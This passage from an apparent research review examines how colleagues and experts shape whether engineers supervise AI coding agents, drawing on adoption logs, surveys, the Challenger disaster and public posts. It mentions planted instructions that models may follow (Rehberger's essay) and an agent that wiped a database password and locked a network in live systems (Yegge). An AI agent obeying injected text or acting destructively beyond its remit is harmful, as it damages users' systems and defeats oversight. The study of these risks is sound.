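The comparison with people on their own may be misleading, though. The highest-ranking person in a group had nobody senior to copy, and still had about 40% lower odds of washing than someone alone. Being in a group may itself reduce washing, perhaps because groups are in a hurry. Among people in groups, having a senior colleague who washed may have helped a little, but the numbers are too small to tell. Some of the twelve medical students interviewed for *Hand hygiene behavior among Sri Lankan medical students during COVID-19 pandemic* described being influenced both by good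 examples from nurses and senior doctors and by bad ones from junior staff who ignored the guidelines.

People may also misjudge how much others affect them. In a Finnish survey of intensive-care staff, *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, nurses and doctors said other people's opinions of their hand hygiene mattered to them, but doctors said so less than nurses. In Chicago, the senior people who failed to wash their hands were all doctors or nurses.

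Another finding from Chicago bears on agents. Partway through the study, the hospital moved to a new building with a sink in every patient's room, and hand washing fell from 53% to 23%. Lankford and colleagues suggest several reasons, including more patients, unfamiliar surroundings and the loss of the hallway sinks. Whatever the reason, making the safe course more convenient wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

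Staff also washed their hands afterwards on 36% of the occasions that called for it, but beforehand on only 9%. Washing beforehand protects the patient, while washing afterwards also protects the person who does it. If people take more care when they are at risk themselves, coding agents are worrying, because a leaked customer database hurts the customers first.

### Who tried a coding agent at Microsoft

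The largest record of who follows whom with an AI agent comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) analysed the company's logs for tens of thousands of engineers, partly to find out who tried Copilot CLI and who kept using it. Copilot CLI is an agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that engineers run by typing commands in a terminal.

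Earlier research on coding agents often relied on traces in public code, where someone who hides their use of AI looks the same as someone who doesn't use it. Microsoft knew which engineers could have used Copilot CLI and which had. The researchers left out engineers who had access to Claude Code, since they already had a similar agent, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026. They followed the rest until 29 April.

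For each week, the researchers asked whether an engineer who had never opened Copilot CLI did so for the first time. They counted a new user as having kept it up if he or she used it on at least five of the first 14 days. They then measured how many of the engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks, for three kinds of colleague:

- Reviewer peers are engineers with whom the person had exchanged at least three code reviews in the three months before the study.
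- Skip-level peers are engineers who report up to the same manager's manager.
- The direct manager either had used the tool or had not.

The model compared engineers within the same week and broad division, so a company-wide announcement or an enthusiastic division could not produce the links by itself. It also controlled for seniority, years at Microsoft, how much code the engineer had been producing, and earlier use of GitHub Copilot in a code editor.

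Each of the three was linked to first use. The study reports changes in odds, and the same change in odds can mean different changes in probability. An engineer with a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week has odds of 2 to 98. Raising those odds by 216% multiplies them by 3.16, to about 6.3 to 98, which triples the chance to about 6%. If the chance was 20% to begin with, the same increase turns odds of 20 to 80 into about 63 to 80, which little more than doubles the chance, to 44%.

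| Colleagues who had used the tool | Odds of first use | A 2% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | 6.1% | 44% | +66% |
| Direct manager | +82% | 3.6% | 31% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | +54% | 3.0% | 28% | similar rise |

Small weekly differences add up. An engineer with a constant 2% chance of trying the tool each week would have a 28% chance of trying it within 16 weeks. At 6.1% a week, the chance would be 63%.

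The links with continued use were weaker for skip-level peers and managers. If 40% of new users would otherwise have kept going, a 66% rise in the odds would make that about 53%, and a 22% rise about 45%. Engineers who already produced the most code had 31% higher odds of continuing than those who had produced none. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor had higher odds of trying the new tool but 12 to 15% lower odds of staying with it, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. Colleagues may have more influence on whether people try a tool than on whether it suits them.

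Murphy-Hill and colleagues write in their summary that first use "spread primarily through social networks", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They later acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily.

The size of the skip-level link is another reason for caution. If engineers learn by watching colleagues, people who review each other's code should have the most influence, because they see each other's work up close. Yet the link was strongest among people who share a senior manager. They may barely know each other, but they probably share goals, budgets and announcements. The result looks more like a shared cause than like one engineer copying another, although reviewers and skip-level peers are often the same people, so their effects are hard to separate. A manager's use is also ambiguous because, as the researchers point out, it may amount to an instruction.

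Shortly after 29 April, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers stopped their analysis before then, because engineers who switched on instructions would have looked like engineers who had chosen the tool themselves. If a senior manager had quietly told a group to try Copilot CLI in February, that group's use would also have looked voluntary, and comparing engineers within broad divisions would not have corrected for this.

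The study's logs record that colleagues used the tool, but not whether the engineer saw them use it or heard about it. The study also doesn't test whether a respected engineer's use influenced colleagues more than anyone else's. In an internal survey the study drew on, one developer thought the tools suited experienced people who can break work into pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use them as well. If that developer is right, a habit that works for a senior may not work for the junior who copies it.

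All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and accept that it may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Their recommendation to make colleagues' use of agents visible would also help to sell the product. This conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the logs are probably more reliable than survey answers would have been.

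None of this measures safety, because an engineer who reads and approves every command counts as a user just the same as one who lets the agent run all night with the passwords to the live systems. The rest of the study measured output. Engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code got about 24% more code changes merged than they otherwise would have, which is a good reason for colleagues to recommend the tools to each other. The researchers call the quality of the extra work the pressing open question.

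### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to safety because it covers how people supervise an agent once they have one. In Claude Code logs, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced people did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

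That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Without permission prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions would rise even if people were paying less attention than before. On the other hand, people approve most prompts anyway, so they may lose less by giving them up than it seems.

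Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, people found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping something dangerous was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done that.

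Experience is the obvious explanation for the rise in auto-approval. Each session that goes well gives a user more reason to trust the agent, which fits the gradual curve. Users also get plenty of practice, since Anthropic later reported that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it. Another reason is that Claude Code then asked for approval of each action by default, so anyone who wanted something else had to change the setting, and some would have done so later than others. That default has since changed, so the same figures today would mean something different.

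Social influence could produce the same curve. If each person switched abruptly on the day a trusted colleague told them to, and that day varied from person to person, the average across thousands of people would still rise smoothly.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of people. It covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included. They may have been keen to auto-approve from the beginning. They probably also work among other heavy users, and so hear more remarks about agents as well as gaining more experience themselves.

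The beginners' figure is the hardest to explain by experience alone. They let the agent run unsupervised in a fifth of their sessions, although they had to opt in and had little history with the product. Some had presumably used other agents before or had an older account. Others must have got the idea from a colleague, a video, the documentation or some other source. If offhand remarks influenced people in these data, they probably did so most in the first few sessions, before people had much evidence of their own.

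Anthropic's data can't settle whether engineers loosen their settings because of experience or because of their colleagues, since the data don't show who works with whom. A large employer's logs could help separate the two. If experience is the main cause, engineers who work alone should loosen their settings at about the same rate as engineers in teams. If colleagues matter, settings should be similar within teams, and people who change teams should drift towards the habits of the team they join. The new team's deadlines could also cause that drift, so it would not prove that colleagues were the cause. But homophily is a less likely explanation if the person was unlike his new colleagues before he moved.

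The two causes also reinforce each other. The senior engineer sounds relaxed because hundreds of her own sessions have gone well, and someone without that experience picks up her confidence from the remark.

Anthropic's study does estimate risk, but for a separate sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for the harm it could do. Most scored low, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a person's approval. Claude made these judgements from the context of single actions, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were tests. Anthropic also cannot tell what happened afterwards, such as whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place.

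## Surveys, interviews and scenario experiments on AI at work

Microsoft's usage records show that engineers were more likely to try an agent when their colleagues already used it, but they don't show what those engineers thought the rules were or whom they had listened to. Researchers have to ask people to find that out. People's answers are weaker evidence than logs of what they did, but there is little other evidence of what they believed. Most of this research also covers chatbots or AI in general, and only a few researchers have asked how people supervise an agent.

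### Who knows the rules

Between July and September 2026, a staff member at a private software company interviewed colleagues by video call about how they used AI. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, reports that 65 of them answered a question about AI policy. Of these, 41 knew of no policy, 18 had heard of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew and followed it. In total, 59 of the 65 (91%) were unaware or unclear, as were 31 of the 36 people (86%) who used AI most often.

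Verì doesn't establish that the company had a policy. If it had none, the 41 were right, though 24 people believed one existed. Verì interviewed whoever was available and willing, and the question had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it. Few would have chosen that option in front of a colleague anyway, so the six who said they followed the policy may include some who didn't.

One group of ten was also asked whether AI took actions for them and under what control. One said it acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it took no actions and four were unsure. The group is too small to generalise from, but people who don't know whether an agent asks for approval before acting can't follow a rule requiring it to do so.

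*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, five months after OpenAI began selling a version for large companies. It compared the 103 who knew of an employer policy on such tools with the 121 who said that their employer had none or that they knew of none. The rule people reported most often was to remove identifying details before typing anything in.

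Everyone then judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data, and on average they got 36% right. People who knew of a policy did somewhat better but still averaged less than 40%. About 90% missed that OpenAI did not guarantee to anonymise personal information. "Unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so some of these people may have had doubts.

People with a policy also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Among people without one, those who worried more about privacy used it less often and for fewer tasks. Nirschl and colleagues found no such link among people with a policy, and concluded that employees rely on their own judgement when they have no rules.

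That is plausible, but the people with rules used the tool more widely while knowing only slightly more about where their data went, so a policy may reassure people more than it teaches them. The comparison can't show that policies caused these differences, because attentive employees are more likely both to notice a policy and to know how ChatGPT stores data. The study also fitted a separate model to each group, so a link that is clear in one group and unclear in the other may not differ between them.

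### What employees take the strategy to be

If few employees know the written rules, most must get their idea of what the employer wants from somewhere else. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, studied where, using a panel run by Gallup, the polling and management consulting firm where Makridis works. Gallup surveyed more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026, many of them more than once. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%.

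Employees who said that their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be in that group than employees who didn't. Makridis found that the most reliable sign that an employee would see a clear strategy was having received meaningful feedback in the past week. Feeling connected to the organisation's culture and trusting its leaders were also associated with seeing one, though less strongly. Makridis suggests that employees infer the "strategy" much more from their managers' day-to-day behaviour than from formal announcements.

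Makridis's suggestion resembles Zohar's account of decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, but there is little evidence for it. Once Makridis allowed for other workplace practices, employees who rated their feedback one standard deviation higher were only about four percentage points more likely to see a clear strategy. Gallup asked employees, not employers, so nobody checked whether a written strategy existed. A company that trains its managers to give good feedback may well also write a better strategy and explain it properly.

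The 27-point gap is large, but a panel can't prove that clarity causes use. Somebody who starts using AI every day has more reason to read the strategy, so use may produce the sense of clarity. Industry could also explain the gap. About 60% of technology employees used AI frequently, compared with about 15% in hospitality, travel and food, and a software company is probably more likely than a hotel to have an AI strategy. Makridis included industry and occupation only in a check on the main results. Following the same people over time rules out the effect of fixed traits such as temperament, but somebody who moves to a better-run company changes managers, tools and colleagues at the same time.

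People who use AI often don't necessarily use it carefully. An employer can clearly tell staff to use AI for everything without warning them not to enter passwords.

In the panel, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently at the end of 2025, compared with just over 20% of employees who managed nobody. Employees who look to senior leaders for cues will therefore mostly see enthusiasm. Much of it will come from people whose own work with AI may give an engineer very little guidance on what an agent should be allowed to do to a database.

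### What managers have heard lately

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how easily new information changes managers' views on AI. They recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

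The video about lost jobs made managers less willing to adopt AI in their teams and to argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the average of the managers who had watched the neutral video, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. The video about productivity had no detectable effect overall, probably because most managers already liked AI. About 70% had expected their team to use more of it in the coming year. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the productivity video increased willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

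The videos were assigned at random, so they caused these differences, whereas the Gallup data can't establish what caused its gap. A manager's opinion of AI, and presumably what they say about it, may depend a good deal on what they watched that week. This is another example of the two-step flow, with the manager as the go-between.

Merritt and colleagues measured what managers said they intended to do, minutes after the video. They did not check a month later whether the managers had acted on those intentions, or ask employees whether they had noticed anything. The video was also about jobs, so the study offers little evidence of how managers would react to news that an agent had deleted a customer's files. Calling managers gatekeepers also assumes that staff go through them before using AI, but some people use it without telling anyone.

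### Going against colleagues and going against the boss

Zohar's trials left open whether a colleague can influence people as much as a supervisor. Kornowicz and colleagues compared the two in an experiment in which 245 people in the United Kingdom each read a short scenario and imagined themselves in it.

Participants read a story in which they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. Unsure how to begin, they saw that their colleagues usually asked an AI tool for advice or, in other versions, a senior analyst. Some versions showed their superior instead of their colleagues. The story then told them whether they had chosen the AI tool or the analyst, and that the client was disappointed with the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice on a five-point scale.

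Regret was about 0.25 points higher when the choice went against what others did, and about 0.89 points higher when the choice was to use AI. The increase for AI was about 1.14 points where asking the analyst was normal and about 0.62 points where using AI was normal.

So a bad result hurts less when people got it by doing what everyone else does. If people anticipate this, each colleague who lets an agent run unchecked makes it a little easier for the next to do the same, because a mishap would look like bad luck instead of a personal lapse. Granovetter's threshold model assumes that people care how many others have gone first, and this could be one reason they do.

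Regret was 0.16 points higher when the person observed was the superior, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.106). Kornowicz and colleagues call the influence of the two sources comparable, but their test does not rule out a real difference. The plausible range runs from slightly below zero to about 0.36 points, and the upper end is larger than the whole effect of breaking the norm.

It also pools people who followed the norm with people who broke it, so it is not quite the right test. The study's table of averages allows a more direct comparison. Going against colleagues raised regret by about 0.24 points, and going against the superior by about 0.22. These are nearly the same, but each of the eight groups had only 22 to 36 members, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

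The story also gave the superior no chance to praise or punish anyone. The researchers left out approval on purpose, to study only what people do, and they suspect that the superior's higher status did not come across clearly. Their result is therefore compatible with Zohar's view that supervisors matter because they hand out rewards. It suggests that a boss may be no more persuasive than a coworker when a newcomer only watches how others work. The participants did not choose anything themselves, and regret about an imagined report is only indirect evidence of how people behave at work.

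### Developers who know about the incidents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, came closest to measuring the careful use of agents. In August and September 2026 they surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily. The developers said how often they approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or changing live systems, without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type, including 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

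The researchers also asked developers whether they knew of any security or privacy incident, or any concerning practice, involving agents. Of the 147 who did, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not.

That gap is an odds ratio of about three. Among the developers who were aware, 103 often approved without a close look and 44 did not, while among the rest 20 did and 26 did not. The odds ratio fell only to 2.76 when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long each developer had used agents, and for how they had recruited the developer. They adjusted for use because somebody who works with agents all day hears more stories and faces more permission prompts, which could explain the gap. Applied to the 43% of the other developers who often approved without a close look, the adjusted ratio would give about 68% among those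 who were aware, with a plausible range from 50% to 82%.

Heavier use could still account for much of the gap. "Daily" covers both a developer who gives an agent one small job a day and one who keeps four agents busy all day, and they see very different numbers of prompts. Causation could also run the other way. The researchers' example of a concerning practice was agent-written code with passwords in it, and people who supervise their agents loosely are more likely to come across such things in their own work. Some of the gap may also reflect honesty, if people who understand security are more willing to admit that a quick glance isn't a review.

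More than 60% of the developers were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. Wu and colleagues also paired each kind of concern with each kind of safeguard, such as restricting what an agent can reach, and found no reliable link in any of the 80 pairs. Concern was linked to some privacy habits, such as taking sensitive details out of a prompt.

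Wu and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Nirschl and colleagues, who found that worried people used ChatGPT less if they had no policy to guide them. Both results can hold if worry mostly affects whether people use a tool, and has much less effect on how they supervise it. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, so their sample excluded anyone who had stopped out of worry.

None of this shows that warnings make people careless. Testing that would take an experiment like the one on managers, in which randomly chosen developers hear about an incident and researchers record what each developer approves over the following weeks. Merritt's managers reacted strongly to bad news, but they were stating a plan a few minutes after hearing it. Their answers may not predict how a developer handles the fortieth approval request of the day, which involves no planning.

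The survey does show that developers can know about incidents and still approve actions without looking, so the number of people who remember a warning is the wrong measure of its effect. A warning also doesn't make the approval prompt any easier to judge. Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action unread.

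How a warning is given probably matters too. A colleague who describes a disaster and then carries on exactly as before also signals to everyone that carrying on is sensible.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were hardly better than others at checking what agents did. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A colleague known for careful code reviews may therefore be a poor model for permission settings. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, may be poor models too, since they reported more approvals without close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

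How much freedom developers gave their agents also varied far more between developers than between activities such as testing or planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for about 2%. Habits picked up from colleagues could explain much of the difference between developers, but so could temperament and employers' rules, and the researchers didn't ask where the habits came from. Half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, which hints at social pressure, though the correlation is weak (0.21).

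These findings are all self-reported by developers. The researchers recruited most of them through social media and referrals. They discarded about two-thirds of the responses from that channel that had passed basic checks, mostly because people had finished too fast. The developers may also have had good reason to skip some reviews, since many actions are harmless.

### Safeguards that nobody else knows about

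The gap between knowing and doing also appeared when researchers watched people work. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then gave 14 of them a coding task with an AI agent. Although they had discussed security minutes earlier, none of the 14 mentioned it in their first instruction to the agent (elsewhere the paper reports that 12 of the 14 did not). Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

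Two of the 14 participants succeeded. One saw that the agent's code would let any user edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he admitted he hadn't thought of. Bappy and colleagues found that neither experience nor having grown up with AI tools predicted who would do well, but they could hardly have detected a pattern with only two successes and nobody with more than five years in the job.

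Some of the engineers had invented their own safeguards. They restricted what their agents could do, reused instructions that spelled out security requirements, or routinely asked what was still unsafe. These safeguards worked when people used them, but no employer had suggested them and no tool supported them.

Security researchers found something similar long before coding agents existed. In 2014 Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse coined the term "shadow security" after analysing 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Some employees took security seriously but couldn't get their work done under the official rules, so they devised alternatives they thought were safe enough. The company's security staff usually didn't know. The researchers argued that organisations should learn from these workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them, because they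 show which protections employees find workable.

Kirlappos's employees were working around rules that didn't fit, while the engineers in Bappy's study were mostly working things out without guidance. In both cases, good and bad ideas may stay with the person who had them. An employee who feels safe with a home-made arrangement can be wrong about it and has nobody to point that out.

### Hidden use

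Colleagues can copy only what they can see, and many people hide their AI use. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in professions from law to astrophysics who used generative AI at work every week. None worked for an employer that banned it.

They valued learning from each other. One software engineer discovered in a weekly meeting that Microsoft's Copilot could write tests for his code, which hadn't occurred to him, and he went to try it. Yet many removed the signs of AI from their own work. Some feared disapproval, like the trainee solicitor who found it best not to mention AI to older colleagues. Others wanted better work, or took pride in output that nobody could trace to AI.

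When people hide their use of AI, their colleagues can't see their careful habits or their careless ones. One social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. She thought he was a genius, and he was happy to be the person everyone came to. She never learned that a chatbot could fix the formula, or that its answer needed checking. If he removed confidential figures before pasting the formula in, she didn't learn to do that either.

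The AI use that stays visible is a biased sample. People who talk openly about AI are presumably those with the least to fear from doing so, such as confident or senior staff. If cautious users stay quiet, newcomers will get their idea of normal use from their boldest colleagues.

One of Xia's interviewees, who manages social media, used ChatGPT on a big screen that others could see and deliberately did not hide it. But he advised people new to the field not to rely on it too much. By Henrich's account, his juniors would have followed his example rather than his advice.

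A cybersecurity engineer gave a different reason for silence. Her employer's AI policies were still in draft, so she wouldn't want to admit that she used AI every day. She thought everyone did, but "no one is saying it to each other". Her account suggests that a missing policy can also suppress the informal signals that might have taken its place. In this case, it silenced the person whose example on security would have been most useful.

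Xia and colleagues interviewed too few people to say how common any of this is. The figures they cite come from other sources and need care. One is from a 2024 poll of 31,000 knowledge workers by Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn. About 78% reportedly brought their own AI tools to work, though the percentage may cover only those who already used AI. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, and a finding that staff started using AI before their employers adopted it helps Microsoft sell more.

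They also cite research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Either people understate their own use, in which case surveys of AI use at work all give figures that are too low, or they overestimate everyone else's. If they overestimate others' use, employees believe in a descriptive norm that doesn't exist, and some may be trying to live up to it.

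Xia's interviews, held in December 2024 and January 2025, were mostly about chatbots, whose help can show in the finished text. People can hide more with coding agents, because finished code doesn't show whether anyone read the agent's requests before approving them.

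## Case histories of experts talking about unsupervised agents

Many people hide how they use AI, but some well-known engineers describe in public how they let agents run. Their posts and talks stay online, so anyone can compare what they said with what happened next. The fullest record of experts getting used to a risk together is much older and comes from NASA.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

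On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from a joint in one of the booster rockets. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings for years, and NASA had kept flying.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent a decade studying why. She called what she found the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, repeated launch after launch:

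1. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They analysed what had caused it and what it could lead to.
4. They officially accepted the risk, and managers agreed.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, and the accepted damage became a precedent.

Because the engineers compared each flight's damage with what they had accepted before, the limit on acceptable damage could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the first acceptance mattered most. The engineers had expected no damage. When they found some, their analysis showed that a second ring would hold if the first failed, so they judged the joint safe.

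The engineers found a reason not to worry about each later sign of danger. They would trace a problem to something like a piece of lint, fix it, and then see several flights without the problem. The worst damage up to that point followed three freezing nights in January 1985, but they thought Florida was unlikely to get that cold again. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. Even this reassured them, because they knew their new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, and they had predicted the erosion they were seeing.

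The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that managers under pressure to meet a schedule had ignored worried engineers. Vaughan found that the engineers who protested on the last night had written the risk assessments themselves, and for years had advised managers that damaged O-rings were acceptable and recommended that the shuttle fly. The managers had also followed NASA's launch rules, which is why she described the disaster as a product of conformity.

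The engineers' earlier judgements weakened their final warning. On a conference call the evening before the launch, they recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. But their hurriedly prepared charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had given trouble at 75°F. Some of the charts came from presentations in which the same engineers had recommended launching.

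NASA managers angrily challenged the analysis. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. When a NASA manager then asked whether anyone had anything more to say, nobody spoke. The 34 people on the call were at three sites and could not see people at the other sites, and those outside the engineers' site did not know that the engineers still objected. While the engineers were off the line, the senior NASA official had been listing people to phone to stop the launch, but the engineers were unaware of this.

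When nobody on the call objected to the senior engineer's remark about her agent, the junior colleague took the silence as agreement.

The comparison is limited because NASA's engineers gave their judgements in signed documents, which are not informal expert signals. But Vaughan extended the lesson to informal signals when she advised wildland firefighters that each of them sends signals to the others. Her example was the Mann Gulch fire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana in 1949. One of the crew, Navon, stopped to take photographs, which suggested to the others that all was well. Later the foreman, Dodge, lit a fire to burn off the grass and make a place to shelter. The crew had never seen this done, and they did not join him even though he was their leader. An unfamiliar precaution may need an explanation even when an expert takes it.

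Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her other interviewees offered only minor corrections, though several of them had reason to welcome a book that cleared them of misconduct. She had also predicted another accident, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart after NASA had grown used to foam falling off the fuel tank. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' report echoed her findings, but she worked with the investigators, which makes the report weaker support for her account. Her prediction is also weak evidence, because it is easy to predict that a dangerous vehicle will crash again.

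### Agents that worked last time

Luu (2015) used Vaughan's idea in *Normalization of deviance* to explain why software companies tolerate bad practices. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to AI agents in an essay that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) recommended and quoted at length.

Rehberger argues that AI models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has planted other instructions in what they read. Companies let them take consequential actions anyway. This usually goes well, so the companies relax or drop their oversight and come to believe they are secure because nobody has successfully attacked them yet.

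Near misses are harder to see with agents than they were with the shuttle. NASA's engineers examined the boosters after each flight and could see how badly the O-rings had burned. When an agent nearly does something disastrous, the user sees a finished task, and the near miss is at best a line in a log that nobody reads. Unlike cold weather, attackers also adapt, so a user can learn very little from a record of safe runs about an attacker who hasn't tried yet.

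Even without attackers, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger, a record that could not rule out a loss rate of one flight in nine. A senior engineer with 750 clean sessions can rule out a rate much above one mishap in 250, which may be good enough for her. But if 10,000 employees each ran one session a day at that rate, the company would have 40 mishaps a day.

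Rehberger's essay is an argument by analogy and does not measure how any company's oversight has changed. The rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users fits his account, but it may also be justified, because agents have improved and some checks that made sense in 2024 may now be unnecessary. Relaxing a check is normalisation of deviance only if the check is still needed. The people relaxing it are poorly placed to judge this, as NASA's engineers were when they thought they understood the shuttle's booster joint better each year.

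### A throwaway post

Vaughan's shuttle research also showed how hindsight can bias the choice of evidence. Fifteen working engineers took part in the conference call, but the commission heard only from the seven who had opposed the launch. The investigators already knew the outcome and looked for people who had foreseen it.

Famous remarks about AI agents present the same problem, because we know about them only because they spread. Engineers make countless similar remarks that nobody repeats. A case history can therefore show that a remark can spread in a particular way, and what listeners did and did not know as it spread, but not how often remarks spread that way. It also cannot show how strongly a remark influenced people, because nobody compared those who heard it with similar people who didn't.

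In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted about a way of programming he called "vibe coding". The programmer tells an AI what to build, accepts everything it produces without reading the changes, and pastes in any error messages until the program works (Osmani, *Agentic Engineering*, 2026). Karpathy wrote that this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. A year later he described the post as a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet" that he had fired off without thinking (quoted in gu-log, *Vibe Coding Turns One*, 2026).

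His readers saw a famous AI researcher cheerfully giving up code review, but they couldn't see the code or how he worked when a mistake would matter. His skill is in building AI models, and anyone who took the post as advice on securing a company's software was extending his authority to another subject, as prestige bias leads people to do.

The phrase "vibe coding" spread well beyond weekend projects, and the limit Karpathy had put on it mostly fell away. Jankowski (2025) notes in *Vibe coding was real. The walkback is the lesson* that the dictionary publisher Collins made it the Word of the Year for 2025. On IBM's website, Gutowska (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agentic engineering as a professional practice by contrast with vibe coding. Osmani complains that people now use the phrase for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work under human oversight, and that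 the confusion does damage.

In February 2026, Karpathy proposed replacing "vibe coding", the term he had introduced a year earlier, with "agentic engineering". According to JLW Newsletter's *Vibe Coding*, he explained that programmers now mostly direct agents and act "as oversight". He was correcting his original remark with a more careful one.

Nobody has documented whether the post changed how anyone reviews code. TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* says that it captured something many people were already feeling, because AI models had just become good enough to write working programs. If so, Karpathy may have named a habit that better tools were causing anyway, much as Lederle's advertising, rather than colleagues, may have persuaded the doctors. The name could still matter, because someone embarrassed to admit that they don't read their agent's code may find it easier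 to say that they are vibe coding. Their colleagues then hear about a habit that they would otherwise not have noticed.

Karpathy also said that after 17 years on the site he still couldn't predict which of his posts would take off. An organisation that hopes to start a careful habit with one well-placed remark probably can't predict whether that remark will spread either.

### Warnings from people who do it anyway

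In July 2025 the programmer Steve Yegge wrote that he loved giving his coding agents increasing freedom to see how far he could push them. He had not yet given them access to his bank account, but he had let one into his live systems on Google Cloud, where it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He called running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid" and said people should do it only if they are willing to take dangerous and stupid risks.

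Readers of this passage learned more than people usually do from a colleague's shared screen, because Yegge described a failure and its consequences for him. They could also see that he had recovered and was still enjoying himself. Vaughan would call this a mixed signal, a sign of danger followed by a sign that all is well. If Henrich is right, readers will probably give more weight to what Yegge does than to his warning. His last sentence also leaves room for readers to do the same, since many confident engineers would say that they accept the risk.

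The only documented consequence is that Willison (2025) republished the passage on his blog. The republished passage does not describe how Yegge had isolated the agent, or whether he had, so readers could not have used it to copy any precautions he took.

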